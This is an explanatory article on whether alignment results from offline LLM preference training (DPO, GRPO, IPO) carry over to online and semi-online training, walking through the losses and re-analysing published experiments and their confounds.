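# Do offline alignment results hold in online and semi-online training, and how can that be tested fairly?

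## What are offline, semi-online and online training, and what would it mean for a result to transfer?

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model is good at continuing a document but unreliable at following instructions or refusing harmful ones, so developers train it further. This stage, called post-training or alignment, moves the model towards responses that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct. It can run offline, on responses that exist before training starts; online, on responses that the current model writes during training; or semi-online, on responses from a copy of the model that is refreshed only at intervals.

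Offline experiments take less compute than online ones, so researchers use them to settle many questions about methods, data and settings. The answers may not carry over to online training. "Carry over" has several meanings, and the same results can carry over in one sense but not in another. Distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of what happens inside a training step.

### Rewards, preferences and the reference model

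After pretraining, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate good responses to sample prompts. Later training starts from the fine-tuned model. A frozen copy usually serves as the reference model, which the model being trained should stay close to.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from rewards. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how RL terms apply to language models. Given a prompt x, the model assigns every possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Training the policy shifts probability from some responses to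 others.

Open-ended requests have no answer key for deciding which responses should be more probable. Instead, human or machine labellers compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which makes a preference pair. From many such pairs, developers can fit a reward model, a separate network that gives any response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give even odds and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

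Mathematics and code often allow a more direct reward, called a verifiable reward, in which a program checks the response against a known answer. Exact matching can reject a correct answer written in a different form, such as 0.5 or 1/2 for 2/4, so *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a verification toolkit instead.

With a reward in hand, the standard aim is to find the policy that maximises

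E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is an average over prompts and over the responses that the policy itself writes, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away. The constant β sets the price of moving.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows the first problem in experiments on four public datasets, which tracked the quality of policies as their KL divergence grew. In both online and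 offline training, quality rose at first and then fell. This decline is over-optimisation, where the score being optimised keeps improving while true quality gets worse.

Taken literally, the objective describes online training, because it averages over the policy's own responses. Estimating it requires sampling from the policy, which changes with every update.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a way around that sampling, and it made offline alignment popular. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective above is

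π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model and reweights each response by its reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains expresses the labellers' choices through the policy alone, and the policy can train on them directly. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

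L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Each ratio records how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one response relative to the reference model. The bracket is therefore the margin by which training has favoured the preferred response, and β scales it.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4 ≈ 1.386, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameter updates. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that, because only the margin counts, the preferred response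 can itself lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more.

The DPO loss has the same formula whether y_w and y_l come from a public dataset, the SFT model or a very recent version of the policy. This makes DPO unusually convenient for comparing the regimes. However, how good a policy minimizing the loss can produce depends on which responses the pairs cover, which is the subject of *The Importance of Online Data* (2024).

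### The group-relative advantage in GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the sampling and simplifies the rest. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G rollouts, and a reward model or checker scores them r₁ to r_G. Each rollout i then gets an advantage

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in that group. The advantage says how much better a rollout did than its siblings. If one of four attempts at a problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update makes every token of the correct attempt more probable and every token of the failures less so. The group average replaces the second large network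 that older RL methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) train to predict the expected reward.

*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses this formula unchanged, with rewards from a rule-based checker. Lanchantin and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, which would make the advantages above 0.75 and −0.25. In either version, a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal because every advantage is zero. DPO on verifiable tasks has the same limitation. If all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, there is no preference pair to train on, so Lanchantin and colleagues skip the prompt.

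GRPO places tighter limits than DPO on where its responses can come from. Its full objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it, and clips that ratio to limit how far each update goes. This allows GRPO to train on slightly old responses. Lanchantin and colleagues still ran it only on fresh ones, arguing that the usual proof for such a correction does not cover an advantage computed on whole responses.

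### One training step, and the interval s

In practice, an online system holds two copies of the policy. The trainer receives the updates, and the generator writes responses. In the set-up of Lanchantin and colleagues, a step runs as follows.

1. The generator writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A reward model or a checker scores them.
3. The system turns the scores into training material. For GRPO this is the whole scored group. For DPO it is a pair: the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on open-ended prompts, or a random correct and a random incorrect one in mathematics.
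4. The trainer computes the loss and makes one update.
5. If a refresh is due, the system copies the trainer's weights to the generator.

The synchronisation interval s is the number of updates between refreshes. With s = 1 the generator is always up to date and training is online. With s = ∞ the weights match only once, before training starts, and everything the generator writes could just as well have been on disk from the beginning, which is offline training. Values in between are semi-online. In an imaginary run of 1,000 updates the choice works out like this:

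| Interval s | Versions of the model that write responses | Age of the oldest responses, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (online) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 99 |
| ∞ (offline) | 1 | 999 |

The regimes therefore lie on a scale. For its first 100 updates, a semi-online run with s = 100 trains on responses from the starting model, just as an offline run does, and the two differ only after the first refresh. The effect of a given s also depends on the length of the run and the learning rate. With s = 100, a run of 15,000 updates refreshes its responses many times, while a run of 100 updates is effectively offline. A higher learning rate moves the policy further per update, so responses of the same age are more out of date. In their instruction-following experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so one pass through the set took about 32 updates.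 They used s = 5 and s = 10 in those experiments because s = 100 was too unstable with their settings, but ran s = 10 and s = 100 in mathematics. The older practice of iterative DPO, which trains on the entire dataset before generating new responses, is semi-online training with a long interval.

The reference model can also be refreshed. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it along with the generator in some runs and froze it in others. Below, s refers only to the generator.

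### Fixed data and the model's own data

Researchers disagree on what "online" means. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) calls training online when feedback arrives in real time, and reports that some researchers count RL against a fixed reward model as offline, because such a model cannot keep representing the real world. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) divides online methods into on-policy and off-policy ones. Much of the confusion comes from conflating two properties of the data, which are whether it is fixed in advance or keeps arriving, and what produced it. On-policy data comes from the current policy, and off-policy data comes from anything else, including earlier versions of that policy. All four combinations of these properties exist, and Zhao and colleagues, who organize their survey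 by the second property, call the two distinctions related but not identical.

| | The policy in training wrote the responses | Something else wrote them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before training | Samples from the starting model; on-policy at the first update only | A public preference dataset with responses from other models |
| Arriving during training | Online training with s = 1 | Responses that a different model writes while training runs |

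The top left cell is the difficult case. A dataset that a team samples from its own SFT model, labels and then freezes is offline by any definition. It is also fully on-policy at the first update, because the policy is still the SFT model. Each update then changes the policy but not the data, so the data is no longer fully on-policy.

An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* is consistent with this. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. One version sampled answers from the initial SFT model, and the other, online version sampled them from the current policy. The two did about equally well early in training, but the online version did clearly better later. The paper attributes this to the two sources of answers being nearly the same at first and diverging as training continues. That explanation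 is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately.

The label "offline" can cover different experiments. In *DeepSeekMath* it means training on samples from the initial SFT model. Tang and colleagues use it for training on any fixed dataset, regardless of who or what wrote the responses, and they found that offline training improved when the data was closer to the starting policy. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model, but they note that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. When the model that produced such a dataset is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference model on the dataset's preferred responses to bring it closer to that model. A claim that "offline training does worse" may therefore refer to the effect of using fixed data, of using responses from another source, or both.

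### Three claims about transfer

Take two methods, A and B, and train each in both regimes. "Method" can stand for a loss function, a way of choosing data or a setting such as β. The scores here are invented:

| | Offline | Online | Online minus offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 54 | 62 | 8 |
| B's lead over A | 4 | 2 | −2 |

The claim that an offline result holds online could mean three things. It could mean that there is no gap between a method's online and offline scores, which is false here because the gap is 10 points for A and 8 for B. It could mean that the ranking holds, which is true because B is the better method in both columns. Or it could mean that B's lead over A stays the same size, which is false because the lead halves from 4 points to 2. This change in the lead, −2, is the interaction between method and regime, and it equals B's gap minus A's gap.

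If B instead scores 59 online and the other scores stay the same, B's gap shrinks to 5, its lead of 4 becomes a deficit of 1, and the interaction is −5. The ranking reverses even though both methods still score higher online than offline. This happens whenever the interaction has the opposite sign to the offline lead and is larger in size. An interaction of −5 would only cut an offline lead of 10 to 5, but an interaction of −2 would reverse a lead of 1, so narrow offline wins are less trustworthy.

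Some of these claims are stronger than others. If neither method had a gap, the ranking and the size of the lead would both carry over. But a large gap doesn't show that offline experiments are a poor guide to choosing methods. If A and B both gained exactly 20 points online, the ranking and the size of the lead would stay the same. The gap matters to a developer who plans to ship a model trained offline. A developer who uses offline runs to pick a method for a later online run needs the ranking to hold, and also needs the size of the lead to hold if the better method costs more or is harder to build.

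Whether a lead has kept its size depends partly on the unit. Suppose B cuts the share of wrong answers from 50% to 40% offline and from 20% to 16% online. B's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4, an interaction of −6. But B removes a fifth of the errors in both settings, so there is no interaction when the lead is measured as a proportion. Rankings stay the same under any change of unit that preserves the order of scores.

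Measuring a gap between offline and online training also requires a method that can run in both regimes. Tang and colleagues chose IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), a relative of DPO, for this reason. Its offline and online versions share the loss and hyper-parameters and differ only in where the responses come from, whereas it is unclear how to run PPO offline. GRPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues ran only online, poses a similar problem. If a study compares offline DPO with online GRPO, the result combines the effects of changing the regime and changing the method, which cannot be separated using the two scores alone.

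None of the three claims is obviously true or false in advance. Online training tends to win easily in other areas of RL, but Tang and colleagues caution that the usual reason does not apply to preference training. In games or robotics, fresh interaction provides new information about the true reward. In preference training, the online method typically uses a reward model fitted to the same pairs that the offline method trains on, so it adds no new human judgement. Offline training can even do better. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO improved on the baseline, while online DPO barely differed from it.

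### Why researchers work offline anyway

Much research is done offline because sampling during training takes a lot of compute, and because many experiments and groups can reuse a fixed dataset. Lambert describes offline methods as simpler, more stable and quick to iterate on when the data changes, but with a slightly lower ceiling on performance. He says several open training recipes of 2025 used DPO, including those of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, though he regards it as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one.

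Many results therefore come from offline training, and the researchers who produce them have an interest in showing that they also apply online. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a family of offline losses called EXPO, argues that most evidence for online superiority comes from tests of DPO and its close relatives, so a better offline loss might change that conclusion. It adds that offline learning remains useful for prototypes and small budgets, and that analysis of offline losses is relevant online because others already run DPO-like losses on fresh samples.

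That last argument is the kind of extrapolation at issue here. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to 805 instructions, the regression-based variant of EXPO had a length-corrected win rate of 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO. Both had trained offline on the same fixed data. Others run DPO-like losses online, which shows that EXPO could be run that way too, but not whether its 3.6-point lead would grow, shrink or reverse.

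Some developers do not assume that offline results will transfer to online training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which presents a family of open models, swept the learning rate, batch size and β for offline DPO and again for online DPO. Repeating the sweep is cautious, but it gives up part of the saving that made offline experiments attractive.

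## How large is the gap when one method is trained both ways?

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta trained one model with DPO both online and offline. Online training scored 3 to 5 percentage points higher than offline training in mathematics and 12 to 30 points higher in chat. They varied the synchronisation interval s within a single training system, which isolates the effect of the regime better than comparing two separate recipes. But the online and offline runs may also have differed in ways other than s, and those differences are probably not the same in mathematics as in chat.

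### The design

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters that already follows instructions. The mathematics problems came from NuminaMath, a large public collection. The team dropped proofs, multiple-choice questions and synthetic problems, which left 261,440 problems, and held back 1,980 for validation and 1,980 for testing. They tested the trained models on the held-back NuminaMath problems, Math500 and AMC23, sampling 50 answers to each problem and averaging the accuracy.

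For chat, the team used 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT, and scored the responses with Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model. From each run, they kept the saved copy with the best length-adjusted reward on a few hundred held-out prompts. They tested these models on AlpacaEval 2, using the length-corrected win rate, and on Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark of open-ended requests. They ran each benchmark with two judge models, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o.

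Within each domain, all the DPO runs used the same β, learning rate and batch size. The same checker or reward model also labelled the data in every regime, so a better labeller cannot explain the gap.

### Results in mathematics

| Accuracy in % (error) | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
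| Semi-online DPO (s = 100) | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO (s = 1) | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500, 3.2 on NuminaMath and 4.1 on AMC23. Offline training still raised Math500 accuracy by 6.3 points over the starting model, a little over half of the 11.3-point gain from online training. It achieved a similar share of the online gain on AMC23 and 44% of it on NuminaMath.

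Lanchantin and colleagues describe the errors in brackets as standard errors over 50 random seeds, but those seeds vary the sampled answers, not the training run. The size of the errors suggests that they describe the spread between single passes through a test set. For 500 problems, that spread would be at most about 2.2 points, which is consistent with the reported 1.1 to 1.6, while an average over 50 passes would have a standard error about seven times smaller. If that reading is right, chance in sampling answers is very unlikely to explain the gap. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because the errors don't cover it and a second offline run with a different seed might have finished a point or two higher or lower.

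### Results in chat

The chat table in the paper has its two middle columns under each other's headings. A later table repeats some of the same results under GPT-4o, with 32.0 on AlpacaEval for the starting model and 62.8 for online DPO, and those numbers match a column labelled Arena-Hard in the first table. The format of the errors confirms the mix-up, since the team gives a single standard error for AlpacaEval and a two-sided 95% interval for Arena-Hard. With the headings corrected, the results are:

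| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 (1.3) | 32.0 (1.6) | 21.3 (−2.2, +1.7) | 27.8 (−2.1, +1.8) |
| Offline DPO (s = ∞) | 53.2 (1.5) | 39.4 (1.7) | 38.3 (−2.8, +2.2) | 38.2 (−2.1, +2.9) |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 10) | 81.6 (1.0) | 61.1 (1.6) | 59.4 (−1.6, +1.4) | 43.0 (−1.6, +1.6) |
| Semi-online DPO (s = 5) | 78.7 (1.2) | 58.5 (1.5) | 60.7 (−1.9, +2.4) | 49.8 (−2.2, +2.2) |
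| Online DPO (s = 1) | 83.1 (1.0) | 62.8 (1.5) | 60.1 (−1.8, +1.6) | 50.4 (−1.7, +1.9) |
| GRPO (online) | 75.2 (1.2) | 59.1 (1.4) | 55.0 (−1.7, +1.8) | 54.3 (−1.5, +1.6) |

Online DPO scores higher than offline DPO by 29.9 and 23.4 points on AlpacaEval under the two judges, and by 21.8 and 12.2 points on Arena-Hard. The average gaps are about 27 and 17 points. Lanchantin and colleagues instead report relative gains, averaged over the judges, of 56.6% on AlpacaEval and 45.6% on Arena-Hard. They calculated those figures using the wrong headings, and the corrected gains are about 57.8% and 44.4%.

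The gap between offline and online training looks several times larger in chat than in mathematics, but online training also raised the chat scores much more. As a share of the online improvement, the results in the two domains are fairly close. Offline DPO achieved 44% to 56% of that improvement in mathematics. In chat, it achieved 44% to 46% on three of the four measures and 24% on the other, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o.

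Some of the chat improvement may reflect longer answers rather than better ones. The team found that Athene-RM-8B tends to score long answers higher, and that responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. To counter this, they chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward and used benchmarks that control for length, though such corrections are rarely perfect. With GPT-4o as judge, the 8-billion-parameter online model beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval by 62.8 to 43.5 but lost to it on Arena-Hard by 50.4 to 56.4, so the AlpacaEval figure probably overstates how much the model improved.

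Training online on chat alone also cut Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. The team did not report Math500 accuracy for the offline chat model, which may have lost less because it learned less. The gap on the trained task therefore does not account for possible losses on other tasks.

### What else differed between the runs

Each chat run made 1,500 updates with 32 prompts per update, or about 47 passes through the 1,000 prompts. In the online run, the current policy wrote new responses on every pass, which produced up to 48,000 different preference pairs. If the offline run used one stored pair per prompt, it trained on the same 1,000 pairs about 47 times each. The gap would then reflect both the age of the responses and the repetition of the data.

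Lanchantin and colleagues do not specify whether the offline run reused stored pairs or kept drawing new responses from the frozen starting model. The appendix lists the optimiser settings, the batch sizes and the treatment of the reference model, but not this. The team's tracking of rollout randomness throughout offline training in mathematics hints at new draws, since it would make most sense if a model was still generating the rollouts. If the chat run used new draws, repetition would not be a problem, and the gap would reflect outdated responses alone.

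Repeated training on the same data can severely damage a model. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on a fixed set of 8,321 program submissions. Their smallest model peaked after four passes and solved no test problems by the seventh. Other models also collapsed after extended training. However, they used a policy-gradient loss with a far higher learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the model that collapsed by the seventh pass, against 10⁻⁶ in the Meta runs. At 10⁻⁶ or below, they did not see the warning sign they had identified, which was growing variance in the log-probabilities of the training tokens. Forty-seven passes with DPO at the lower rate may therefore have been harmless. Choosing the best checkpoint would also have protected the offline chat run from late collapse, but it would not have given that run more varied data.

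Repetition is a much weaker explanation in mathematics. With about 257,000 training problems and batches of 64, one pass takes roughly 4,000 updates. Even 15,000 updates, the team's limit for its runs on mixed tasks, would be fewer than four passes.

The mathematics runs had a different problem, which was the reference model. The team refreshed it together with the generator in the online and semi-online runs but froze it in the offline run. This changes what the DPO loss does. At s = 1 the reference model equals the policy before every update, so both log-ratios in the loss are zero and the gradient is always

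−(β/2) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ]

In the online run, every update pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. The strength of this push stays the same however far the policy has moved, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back towards the starting model. In the offline run, the push on a pair weakens as the policy's margin over the fixed reference grows. The online policy was freer to move away from the starting model, so some of the 5-point gap on Math500 may come from that freedom rather than from fresh responses.

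The team treated the reference model differently in the two regimes because, when they froze it in online mathematics training, the responses became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, and an unstable run could take the resulting trend toward short answers to an extreme. Matching the reference model across regimes would have meant comparing a working offline run with a broken online one, or finding new settings for the online run.

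The reference model stayed frozen in every chat run, so a moving reference cannot explain the gap in chat. Neither repetition nor the moving reference strongly affects both domains, which makes it less likely that the whole result is an artefact. Still, repetition could have inflated the gap in chat while the moving reference inflated it in mathematics.

The offline runs used the same learning rate and β as the online runs, but the best values may differ between the two. Tuning the offline runs separately might have narrowed the gap.

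### How often the generator needs refreshing

On Math500, DPO scored 58.9% with s = 100, 57.2% with s = 10 and 58.7% with s = 1, so refreshing the generator a hundred times as often produced no measurable gain. The whole gap between offline and online training appeared somewhere between s = 100 and s = ∞, and the team tested no values in that range. A run that refreshed its generator every 1,000 updates could plausibly have scored near either the offline or the online result.

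In chat, s = 5 and s = 10 came close to online training on three of the four measures. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, however, s = 10 scored 43.0 and online DPO 50.4, with intervals that do not overlap, so s = 10 closed only about 40% of the gap between offline and online training. With GPT-4-1106 as judge, the same model closed nearly all of it. On AlpacaEval, s = 5 scored below s = 10 with both judges, even though s = 5 is closer to online training, so differences of a few points between neighbouring values of s are probably noise from training or judging.

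The instability in chat training at s = 100 may be due more to the training settings than to chat tolerating less staleness than mathematics. The offline run used even older responses and still produced a usable model. The team also found that DPO runs often diverged suddenly and that raising ε, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, reduced these collapses. They suggest that when ε is too small, Adam makes updates of almost constant size even where the gradient is close to zero. The mathematics runs used an ε of 10⁻⁴ and the chat runs 10⁻⁸. The chat runs also had a β ten times smaller, which ties the policy more loosely to the reference model.

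*Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) uses semi-online DPO to design proteins, citing the finding that semi-online training is good enough. That finding comes from tests of one 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and chat, which are very different tasks from protein design.

Two newer experiments provide better support by testing GRPO, which the Meta team ran only with s = 1. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 8,000 updates at intervals of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. GRPO's average accuracy on five benchmarks hardly changed up to an interval of 64, then fell at 128. The paper's own method, GGPO, stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% throughout, while a competing method, AGRO, lost 4.2 points between 8 and 128. So the interval at which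 the gap appears depends on the method as well as the task. All these runs are well short of offline training, since even an interval of 128 allows about 62 refreshes over 8,000 updates.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) goes much further towards offline training. Its variant of GRPO divides training into only four stages. In each stage, a frozen policy generates a large set of rollouts, and the trainer then makes many updates on them, using the probabilities stored at generation to correct for changes in the policy since then. On five mathematics benchmarks, the researchers report a better trade-off between accuracy and training time than with standard GRPO. If that result holds up, refreshing the rollouts a few times may be enough to keep most of the benefit of online training.

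### Earlier comparisons

The first large estimates of the gap came in 2024. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in a Google family, with DPO, IPO and a third preference loss called SLiC. The offline runs used existing datasets with human labels. In the online runs, the current policy wrote two responses to each prompt and a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, picked the better one. Human raters then compared the results:

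| Loss and task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summarisation | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, summarisation | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, summarisation | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

The result holds across three losses, but the annotator changed along with the training regime. When Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller annotators for summarisation, the online advantage disappeared. With PaLM 2-L, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82.1% of comparisons judged by another model, Gemini Pro. It won 46.7% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S and 35.8% with PaLM 2-XS. The reversal was smaller with human raters, who gave the version with the smallest annotator an average quality of 3.41 out of 5 and offline DPO 3.46. A large part of the headline gap in summarisation therefore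 seems to come from PaLM 2-L's labels. In a helpfulness test with a larger policy, however, online training still won 59.4% of the time with the smallest annotator.

The size of the gap also depended on when training stopped. In summarisation, online DPO overtook offline DPO only after about 4,000 updates, by which time offline DPO had begun to fall steeply from its peak. For the human comparisons, the researchers picked the best version from each type of training, which is fairer to offline training than comparing the final models.

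Later experiments show that offline and online training can use the same labeller. *Humanline* (2025) used one reward model and one source of prompts for both offline and online DPO, and roughly matched the amount of data, although the online run used a wider variety of prompts.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for finding that PPO beats DPO, but that comparison changes both the method and the training regime. The paper's iterative DPO runs are more useful here because they keep the DPO loss while the model generates new responses and a reward model labels them.

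On a general dialogue dataset, iterative DPO raised the score given by a separate reward model from 0.611 to 0.678, but it did not improve the win rate when GPT-4 was the judge. Both versions beat the dataset's own preferred responses in 55% of cases, and the iterative version lost slightly more often, in 27% of cases compared with 24%.

In the safety experiments, DPO on the stored dataset produced safe responses 71.8% of the time. A first round of training on the starting model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, reached 86.7%, and a second round with refreshed responses reached 99.7%. The first round is effectively offline training on the model's own samples, so about half of the 28-point improvement came before any refresh. The second round also added more training and a new reference model, so the remaining 13 points are not purely an effect of fresh data. When Xu and colleagues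 removed pairs in which both responses had the same safety label from the stored dataset, offline DPO reached 95.8%, which reduced the gap from 28 points to 4.

Their results on code show that comparing different methods can be a misleading way to measure the gap between offline and online training. The models were tested on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and scored by the share of problems they solved when they made 1,000 attempts and submitted ten. The fine-tuned starting model solved 15.2%, offline DPO 0%, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. Moving from offline to iterative DPO, which refreshes the data but keeps the same loss, gained only 3.2 points, while the gap between offline DPO and PPO was 22.4 points. Both DPO models did far worse than the model they started from.

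### Evidence from 2026, including agents and code

Recent work on preference training mostly finds that online or iterative training beats offline training. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), iterative DPO consistently had a higher win rate against the SFT model than offline DPO did. The iterative runs took their labels from a preference model fitted to the original offline pairs, so the improvement required no new human judgement. There are exceptions, such as *CroCo*, where offline training won. The experiments in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also suggest that online training can give disappointing results when the reward model does not keep up with the policy.

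*RTPO* (2026) compares two versions of one method for training agents, which work through a task over many turns and often use tools. The method trains on an episode's turns from last to first. The standard version refreshes the rollout model after each stage, so when training reaches an earlier turn, the updated policy writes everything that follows it. The off-policy version reuses continuations from the initial rollout model and reweights them to correct for the fact that an older model wrote them. With Qwen3-8B on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, the standard version scored 29.13% and the off-policy version 23.30%.

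This gap of 5.83 points is close to the one on Math500 but much less certain. The two scores correspond to 30 and 24 correct answers out of 103. If the test set had 103 questions, the difference is six questions, which chance could easily produce. The off-policy version also adds the reweighting step, which could itself affect the results.

*OffSeeker* (2026) shows that research agents can be trained offline, but it doesn't measure the gap between offline and online training. To avoid the cost of online interaction, the researchers used offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs of task attempts sampled from the SFT model. Measuring the gap would require an online run with the same model, tasks and scoring.

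The coding results of Anand and colleagues have the same limitation. Their offline training improved models from several families within a few hours on a single GPU. On the easiest level of the APPS coding benchmark, their smallest model gained 1.7 points in the share of problems solved on the first attempt, slightly more than the published gains of two earlier RL systems, CodeRL (1.3) and PPOCoder (1.6). But those systems started from other models and trained on APPS, while Anand and colleagues trained on a different dataset. The small lead therefore reflects differences in model, data and method, and can't be used to estimate how the same model would have done with fresh rollouts.

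## Which part of online training produces the gap?

In online training, the current policy generates the responses, the responses change as the policy does, and in preference training a separate model usually labels them. Any of these differences from offline training could produce the gap. It matters which one does, because researchers can reproduce only some of them in an offline experiment. For example, they can relabel a stored dataset with a better preference model, but they can't store responses from a policy that doesn't exist yet.

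Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the causes by changing one factor at a time. They rejected most of the obvious explanations and concluded that the gap comes from sampling from the current policy. Later experiments by another group suggest that the labeller is responsible instead. A third set of experiments suggests that fresh samples help a lot in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

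### The DeepMind set-up

Collecting human judgements for every policy in a large set of experiments is too slow and expensive, so the team simulated them. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human-labelled pairs and treated its outputs as the truth. Unlike a reward model, a preference model takes two responses together and estimates how likely the first is to be better. The team used this "golden" model to relabel every pair, and both regimes started from the relabelled data.

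For the offline policy, the team trained a model with 770 million parameters directly on those pairs. For the online policy, the team first fitted a preference model to the same pairs. This model was the same size as the policy and smaller than the golden model. At each update, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 32 prompts, and the smaller preference model picked the better one. The golden model also judged the trained policies by comparing their responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong opponent. The team had trained that opponent online with the golden model as the labeller.

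The team repeated this on four datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. The team had trained the SFT model on all the responses in these datasets, good and bad, so the offline pairs resembled what the policy wrote at the start. This removes much of the disadvantage of training offline on another model's responses.

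Both regimes used the IPO loss. Let m be the margin from the DPO loss, the bracket that β multiplies there. For one pair, the IPO loss is

L = ( β · m − 1/2 )²

and it is smallest when m = 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the team's default, the target margin is 5. At that point the ratio of the two probabilities is about 148 times what it was in the reference model. With β = 1 the target is 0.5 and the factor is only 1.65, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The DPO loss has no target and keeps falling as the margin grows. (The main text of the paper prints the target as β/2, which would reverse the effect of β. The formula in its appendix, given here, matches the paper's description.)

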